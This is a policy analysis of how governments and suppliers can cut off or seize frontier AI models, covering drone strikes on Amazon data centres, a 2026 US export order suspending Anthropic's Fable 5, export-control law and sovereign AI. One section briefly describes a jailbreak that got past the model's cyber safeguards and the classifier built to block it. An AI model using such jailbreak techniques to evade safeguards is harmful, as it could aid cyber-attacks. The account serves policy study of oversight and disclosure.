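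If a government took over a foreign developer's data centre, courts in two countries could similarly give the same managers opposite orders. The comparison with Nexperia is weak in other ways. China's ban hurt quickly because carmakers use up chips every day, whereas AI chips already in a data centre keep working after new deliveries stop. Each half of Nexperia also needed something the other half made, but a host government with readable weights would not depend on the developer in that way.

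The motives also differ. The Dutch government said it was trying to keep technology from leaving the country, whereas a host that copied a developer's weights would be acquiring technology it did not already have.

Nexperia's Chinese unit shows how much experienced local staff can achieve on their own. It began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had early production running by July and August 2026. Engineers at a Gulf data centre couldn't manufacture replacement chips, but they might well keep the site running after the developer left.

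### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The UAE wanted foreign data centres and had strong reasons to protect them, but Iran still hit some with drones after the United States and Israel attacked it. Amazon said that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026 and that a drone coming down nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reported outages at banks and payment services in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The fire-suppression systems also caused water damage.

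The disruption lasted much longer than the attack. Amazon's service in Bahrain went down again later in March after more drone activity (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and Amazon had suspended billing there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Customers in Bahrain as well as the UAE permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Amazon said most customers had restarted in other countries from backups or from data they could still reach.

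For a frontier developer, a strike stops the model at that site and raises costs, but nobody can read weights from a burnt disk.

Part of the danger came from the home government. Iranian state media said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The UAE could have kept every promise it made to Amazon and still lost the buildings in a war it had not started. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of a data centre. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks.

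On 3 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video singling out Stargate UAE, a data-centre project near Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a spokesman threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The threatened strike did not happen, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

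By September, the UAE was replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had still not signed a lease more than a year after agreeing to take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason for the delay. Iran's security chief has since renewed the country's threats, saying it would attack American-owned data centres in the region if the war resumed, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*.

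Spreading the service across several small sites makes it harder to destroy with drones, but gives thieves more places to try to steal the weights. Every site that serves the model on its own needs a full set of weights, along with guards and technicians whom the developer can trust.

### What the host still needs from abroad

A data centre starts to lose value as soon as a government seizes it. Parts fail, and newer chips elsewhere do the same work with less electricity. According to Help Net Security, researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory compare a country in this position to one that flies combat aircraft it can't build, since suppliers can cut off both.

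This limit takes effect slowly, because the chips keep working after an embargo begins and technicians can repair some machines with parts from others. A government that expects to need the data centre for ten years has to care about replacements, but one that wants to get through a crisis, or to train one model of its own, may not. A government can also run an open-weight model on the seized chips, so the data centre is still useful without the developer's model.

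Software creates a similar dependence, because the manufacturer supplies the programs that operate the chips and fixes their faults. Without updates, the machines will keep running their current models, but they become easier to break into over time and may not run newer models.

Encryption is the developer's best protection against a host that seizes the disks. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the keys, or some means of using them, must be available on site while it runs. The developer can withhold the keys once it suspects trouble, so a government that wanted the weights would do best to copy them secretly while relations were still good.

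## How can a developer's home government cut off access abroad?

A home government can order the developer to stop serving foreigners, even if it controls neither the encryption keys nor the data center. Most developers will obey rather than break their home country's law. The United States gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026 and kept it in force for eighteen days. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

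On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparations for a cyber-attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

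According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide Fable 5 or a second model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the text. The order covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening but kept its older models running.

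Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

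Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could regain access. The licence requirement had ended by then, so officials were influencing who received Mythos 5 without any order in force.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by adding an item to a public list. It can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence, using an "is-informed" letter that takes effect at once.

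BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic used the same instrument but applied to all foreigners worldwide.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, an export-control expert told Reuters (carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain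 countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter but gave no evidence for it. It is also unclear why a rule about military-intelligence users in those countries should apply to an Australian ministry.

The order also treats a foreigner's use of Anthropic's model as an export. The regulations define an export partly as sending or taking an item out of the country. Under their deemed-export rule, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. This rule probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights, but not a foreign customer who only uses the model.

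When the Australian ministry queries a hosted model, it gets an answer but no weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a release, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. There would be little need for the bill if the Commerce Department already had that power.

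The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access to the model eventually gives away some of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* responds with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is helpful, but the regulations explicitly exclude object code and contain no such exclusion for a model's answers.

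Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, before a court had ruled, so the weakness of the legal case made little difference to customers. Anthropic had to decide on a Friday evening whether to risk prosecution, and a legal argument that might win months later could not help it then. HSF Kramer concludes that other companies in this position may also do better to negotiate than to sue.

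### Controls on weights, outputs and access

A government worried about foreigners misusing a model could restrict its weights, certain answers or all use of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers how well American export law supports each choice. In the earlier example, the three restrictions would have quite different practical effects.

| What the government restricts | Fit with existing law | The developer's Gulf data centre | The ministry in Canberra |
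|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Needs a licence before it can receive the weights | Keeps the service, if the developer can host it elsewhere |
| Outputs | Arguable | Can run the model if filters block the listed answers | Loses some answers about security |
| Access | Doubtful | Can't serve foreigners without a licence | Loses the model |

A control on weights would not affect most customers, but it would affect foreign engineers who work on the model, including some whom the developer needs to repair its safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, overstate this effect when they say that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers at the leading American developers. They say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff there are foreign-born, but many foreign-born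 engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the legal definition of a foreign person excludes.

Restricting outputs would match the stated worry most closely. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. A control on outputs also depends on filters, and the two sides disagreed about whether those worked.

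Restricting access meant the government didn't have to sort dangerous answers from harmless ones. The ministry therefore lost help with drafting letters as well as any help it might have had with writing attack code.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had chosen to control weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new category of controlled item for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations by a computer). BIS did not think any existing model met these conditions but expected that some soon would, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

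The rule did not apply to published weights, or to closed models trained with less computing than the largest published one, presumably because there was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a stronger one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released an open-weight model trained with more computing. The rule also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on certain American chips.

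Exporting covered weights would have required a licence for every destination, but the chance of getting one depended on the country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists the favoured countries, for which BIS would presume approval: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. For all others, BIS would presume denial unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. For chips, the rule had three tiers, because it also separated countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, from the large group of countries that were neither embargoed nor favoured. The Gulf states were not among the favoured countries, so the hypothetical developer would have struggled to put its newest weights there.

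The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Kharon reports that the administration objected to the paperwork burden. BIS announced then that it would not enforce the rule, but did not remove it from the regulations until 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Most accounts wrongly say that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although his letter did not rely on it.

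Whatever the rule's faults, allies could read it and tell how they would be treated. Australia would have expected approval to receive model weights. It would also have expected its ministries' service to continue uninterrupted, because the rule did not cover answers from a hosted model. Under the letter of June 2026, however, Australia needed the same licence as China.

### Was the flaw serious?

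David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to that summary, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that a jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. On this account, the government reluctantly turned to export law because the company had put its product ahead of safety.

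Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor weaknesses, all already known. After testing the technique for two weeks, the company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement, but it said every model it tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

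There is more public evidence for Anthropic's version, though most of it comes from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic reported that testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no tests of its own. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic's two posts do not address the alleged refusal.

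Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick cited a new BIS evaluation of the risks when he withdrew the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Since a repair was enough to satisfy officials, the flaw was probably a real reason for the order. The flaw was not necessarily serious, though, because officials who had come to regret the order would also have welcomed a repair that let them withdraw it.

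The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company tried to keep its models out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Kahn (2026) reported on the first night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that some observers suspected retaliation. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

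Anthropic could not easily tell whether the order was oversight or pressure. Lutnick's letter did not identify a fault to repair, and the company learned of the jailbreak orally from officials. CAISI checked the repair, but it is part of the department that issued the order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard process for evaluating its evidence or choosing a proportionate response, even if that evidence was sound. Foreign customers had even less information and were not party to the dispute.

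### Allies and other customers

Losing access to the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some of the work they lost was defensive. Project Glasswing aimed to find weaknesses before attackers did, but its foreign members had to wait while its American members regained access to Mythos 5. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

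Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit in France as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to the newsletter The State of AI. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. If so, the governments whose people had lost access had little say in restoring it. A coalition of companies in Britain, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model at about the same time.

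Competitors responded more quickly. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as direct responses. The advertising surely was, but training a large model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have had the model ready. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of use in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and price probably explains part of it.

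The order gave customers one more reason to switch to downloaded models, which would make it harder to keep their safeguards up to date. Anthropic hosts Fable 5, so its new classifier could protect every user as soon as the service returned. A ministry that runs a downloaded model depends on someone making such improvements, and has to install them itself.

### Will developers now disclose less?

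Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in the model, and within days the government had cut off access for hundreds of millions of people. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model may hesitate to disclose it. An outside company may also hesitate if it depends on the developer or, like Amazon, has invested in it.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might hide a flaw. Suppose the developer loses 10 units from a shutdown, and three in ten reports of a flaw lead to one. The expected loss from reporting is then 3. If outsiders discover one in five unreported flaws, and each discovery leads to a shutdown, the expected loss from staying silent is 2. The developer does better to stay silent unless outsiders find more than three flaws in ten, or the government punishes concealment more heavily than the flaw itself.

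Anthropic has so far promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, which makes jailbreaks harder to conceal. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, since Anthropic's defence mostly concerned the first two factors.

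Anthropic made these promises just after its best product was shut down, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had found the flaw alone. It also made them to only one government. Anthropic said it hoped they might become a template for global coordination, but in that announcement it offered foreign governments no matching rights to information. Disclosure may therefore increase at home without reaching the other countries where the model has servers and users.

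Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, which presumes that the company was trying to comply with the order. If developers can sort users this way, the next order could leave Americans, and so most customers at home, with access. A cut-off would then do less harm to the government that orders it, which would make the threat more believable. In June, American companies lost access to the models too, and Rozenshtein thought that officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American industry.

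### What has replaced the letter

Officials now point to a process that predates the letter. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can then choose trusted partners to get early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

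Anthropic had already cooperated in much this way by working with the government to test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. This cooperation did not protect the company from the government's action ten days after the president signed the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked having the government pick the customers.

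Members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These included what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the restrictions, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler told the July hearing that other departments had not conducted a review, and that an is-informed letter did not require one. He expected the government to write more rules about frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

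The American process is hard to call voluntary when refusing may lead to a shutdown, and foreign governments cannot read its terms. RUSI notes that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but a published law sets out its powers.

BIS published a major rule in November 2026, but it covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and does not regulate an ordinary customer's use of a hosted model. BIS attached the new requirement to the chips, which are plainly exported goods, and so largely avoided the question that made the Anthropic order doubtful. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that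 BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish technical limits for models that concern it. The November rule did not set such limits for access to models, so the department could still send another letter.

### China's powers over its own developers

China has a permanent system for supervising its developers. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a service to the public. Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The regulator can fine a provider, suspend its service or blacklist it, and the state holds small stakes, known as golden shares, in leading AI companies. China has also shown that it will restrain its developers even when this puts them at a disadvantage. When the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip,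 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them.

These powers mainly cover what happens inside China. For exports, the government has a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to send abroad. In August 2020 it added algorithms that personalise recommendations, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The change gave Beijing a say over whether a sale could include the recommendation system. It resembles a control on weights more than it resembles the order of June 2026, because it concerned the transfer of a technology and did not cut off TikTok's foreign users.

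Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China have both shown the legal power and the political will to decide which countries may use their frontier models. Their main example is the American order. The Chinese measures described here are better evidence of legal power than of political will. A foreign ministry that uses a Chinese model on the developer's servers could lose access on Beijing's order, as Anthropic's customers did on Washington's. If the ministry has downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead, China could still forbid the developer to publish the next version, and the ministry would fall behind gradually rather than lose service suddenly.

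## How do cloud and chip suppliers limit what developers and governments can promise?

A government that wants to keep a model from foreign customers can order the developer to cut them off, as the United States did in June 2026. It can also give orders to the developer's suppliers, such as the companies that rent it servers or sell it chips. A developer and a host government may therefore agree on everything and still break their promises, because a supplier has to obey another government.

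*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. For each country, it counts the positions held by the country's companies separately from those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Swiss territory has only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory has four, including chip packaging and testing. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's nationality nor its location is enough on its own to give a government control. Four kinds of supplier matter most in the earlier example of a Californian developer with a data centre in a Gulf state.

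| Supplier | What it can see | What it can refuse | Who can give it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its buyers, and what they reveal about their own customers | New chips and software updates | Its home government, usually the United States |
| Chip factory or packager | The chip's design and who ordered it | To make or finish the chip | The government where it is, and the United States through export law |
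| Data-centre owner | Racks, power use and visitors | Space, electricity and cooling | The host government, and the United States through export law |
| Cloud operator | Customers' identities and payments, how heavily they use the chips, and any data it can read | Accounts and computing time | The host government, its home government, and others where it does business |

### From the factory to the data centre

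American export law covers many chips that other countries make with American technology. National Law Review notes that the law still applies after a foreign company has built the chips into a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and packagers. The agency's November 2026 rule goes further by requiring factories to get a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the chip's designer is on an approved list or meets conditions that depend on nationality. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't meet those conditions, so any that the agency has not already approved face immediate disruption. A Taiwanese factory willing to fill an Israeli company's order may therefore have to wait for an American licence,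 even if neither Taiwan nor Israel objects.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Gulf data centre with 10,000 H100s would cross it by renting 8 per cent of them to one Chinese company.

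According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also binds operators that had no part in importing the chips. A data centre that starts renting to a Chinese company above the threshold needs American permission for machines it already has, because the change of use counts as a new transfer. Operators that were already renting this way when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers must ask for records of a data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the agency presumes that the seller knew of a violation.

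Some data-centre owners provide only space and electricity for their tenants' machines. An advisory on Mondaq, published before the November rule, warned that these owners, even foreign ones, can be liable for restricted chips that a tenant installs. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

Two legal arguments also make it harder for an operator to know what it may promise. WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave the agency authority over all of this, since under earlier guidance, providing computing capacity fell outside export law. The agency says that some of these rentals were already illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The agency now applies those words to data centres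 where a Chinese company is the main remote user. An operator that followed its lawyers' advice in 2024 may therefore have to report itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, also loosened policy by letting the agency judge some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Ten months later, the agency restricted renting chips. A cloud company that signs a five-year contract can therefore promise to follow the rules only without knowing what they will be.

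The November rule also favours American cloud companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A local company needs a licence to receive advanced chips, while an American one is exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. If American companies come to run more of the data centres, the US government will be able to give direct orders to more operators. Host governments may also help enforce the rule. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose chip imports and power use, and that the United States has threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

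### The CLOUD Act

Export law lets the United States block a service, and the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, lets American criminal investigators obtain data that a cloud company stores abroad. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant did not reach emails it kept in Ireland, and the case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its possession or control, wherever it stores the data, if investigators have a warrant or other legal process. The Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it can't read.

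If an American court orders the cloud company to hand over the Australian ministry's questions from the Gulf servers, and the Gulf state's data law forbids it, the company has to break one law or the other. The Act gives providers a special way to challenge an order about a foreign customer who lives abroad, but only if obeying it might break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. If the host country has no such agreement, the company can only ask the judge to weigh that country's law under older, less certain principles.

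European data law creates a similar conflict. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the regulation permits some transfers on other grounds. In June 2025, a Microsoft legal director told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval, but added that this had never happened. Microsoft can let customers hold the encryption keys for their stored data, but this does less to protect the questions they send to a hosted model.

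### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The same access could serve safety. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that regulators rely too much on what developers choose to tell them. Because training and serving a frontier model takes so much computing power, a few cloud companies could help regulators check on developers, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. The paper proposed four roles for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers' computing use, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and cutting off those who break the rules. It proposed that the same duties apply when a developer uses its own data centres.

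Cloud companies already collect billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this information would probably be enough to tell training from everyday use and to estimate how much computing each involved. A cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Without that access, it could tell a regulator that a customer had trained a very large model, but not whether the model was safe.

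In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule of November 2026 brings back part of the idea, as data centres abroad now have to check who owns their customers and may have to turn some away. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it doesn't require cloud companies to check whether anyone has tested a model or guarded its weights.

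This makes the safety version harder to build. Heim and colleagues warned that it would need to work in many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They also warned that foreign governments would have concerns about it. A Gulf government might accept an American cloud company that reports dangerous training runs, but it has less reason to if the same records could help Washington decide which local companies may buy chips.

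### Two disputed disconnections

Two cases from 2025 show how a cloud company can become involved in a conflict between governments. Both concern email and office software, so they provide evidence about cloud services in general but little about AI.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, barring American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denies ever suspending its services to the court as a whole. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official", but did not say who disconnected him. By late October, the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office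 software with a German open-source package, according to the newspaper Handelsblatt.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. A few days later Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email and other services. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. Nayara said Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the European sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft said it was in talks with the European Union about keeping the service going. It is still unclear whether European law required the suspension or Microsoft was being cautious.

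The second case involved an Indian customer, an American supplier and European sanctions. A promise between the American and Indian governments to keep the service running would not have removed the European pressure on Microsoft, which also has a large business in Europe to protect.

In April 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. The pledge was meant to reassure European customers, but Microsoft did not promise to disobey such an order if it lost.

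### Amazon's several roles

When the US government cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, Amazon had conflicting roles. *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter from aicentral, describes it as Anthropic's largest investor, with more than $8 billion in the company. Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud supplier, under a $100 billion computing commitment from April. It sold rival models, which the order did not affect, through its Bedrock service, and its researchers had found the jailbreak. The newsletter reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted officials that day or the next. The head of the export-control agency has denied that the order was based on a phone call.

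Amazon's motive for reporting the jailbreak can't be inferred from its business interests. A long shutdown would have lowered the value of its stake in Anthropic and cost it some of Anthropic's business, though some customers might have switched to other models on Bedrock. Amazon's researchers may have thought the jailbreak was dangerous. But Anthropic learned of it from officials, which suggests Amazon did not tell Anthropic first.

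A cloud company that hosts a model and sells it to its own customers is well placed to find the model's flaws. A developer may give it less access for testing if the company's findings can reach the government before the developer can respond. The developer can't easily switch suppliers, because few others have enough spare computing power. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives Anthropic some protection, because Amazon also loses if Anthropic does badly. A smaller developer whose cloud supplier has not invested in it would not have this protection.

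### Sovereign AI and its foreign partners

Many governments have responded to their dependence by funding what they call sovereign AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, tracked 184 such projects as of June 2026. Of the infrastructure and model projects, 63 per cent have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

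CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects with documented government support, an explicit national purpose and a real investment in computing, models or data. Where a project's budget is disclosed, the minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as government contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services. It therefore omits ministries that only subscribe to a hosted model, although they depend on foreign companies more than most of the included projects do.

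"Partner" means any company whose technology is a critical dependency, including the chipmaker, even without a formal partnership. The entries don't always follow this definition. The one for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists eleven partners, all Korean, even though SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips, according to the same entry. Other entries don't specify the chips. The 37 per cent of projects with no disclosed foreign partner are therefore probably less independent than the figure suggests.

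A project can keep data in the country and still depend on foreign companies for nearly everything else. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud is meant to keep sensitive government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it, using more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, cites Stanford researchers who say that such offers give countries more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. Even the control over jurisdiction is incomplete if an American company runs the servers, because the US CLOUD Act can require that company to hand over data stored abroad.

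Depending on a supplier to train a model is less serious than depending on one to run it. According to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024), Singapore trained its SEA-LION models on Amazon's cloud to meet a need for "sovereign capabilities". If Amazon stopped serving Singapore, the next version might be late, but the country would still have the weights of the existing models.

### Chinese models on American chips

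A model can also run on servers that have no connection with its developer or its developer's government. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese open-weight models to users around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. Bresnick sees a contradiction in American policy, since selling more chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread.

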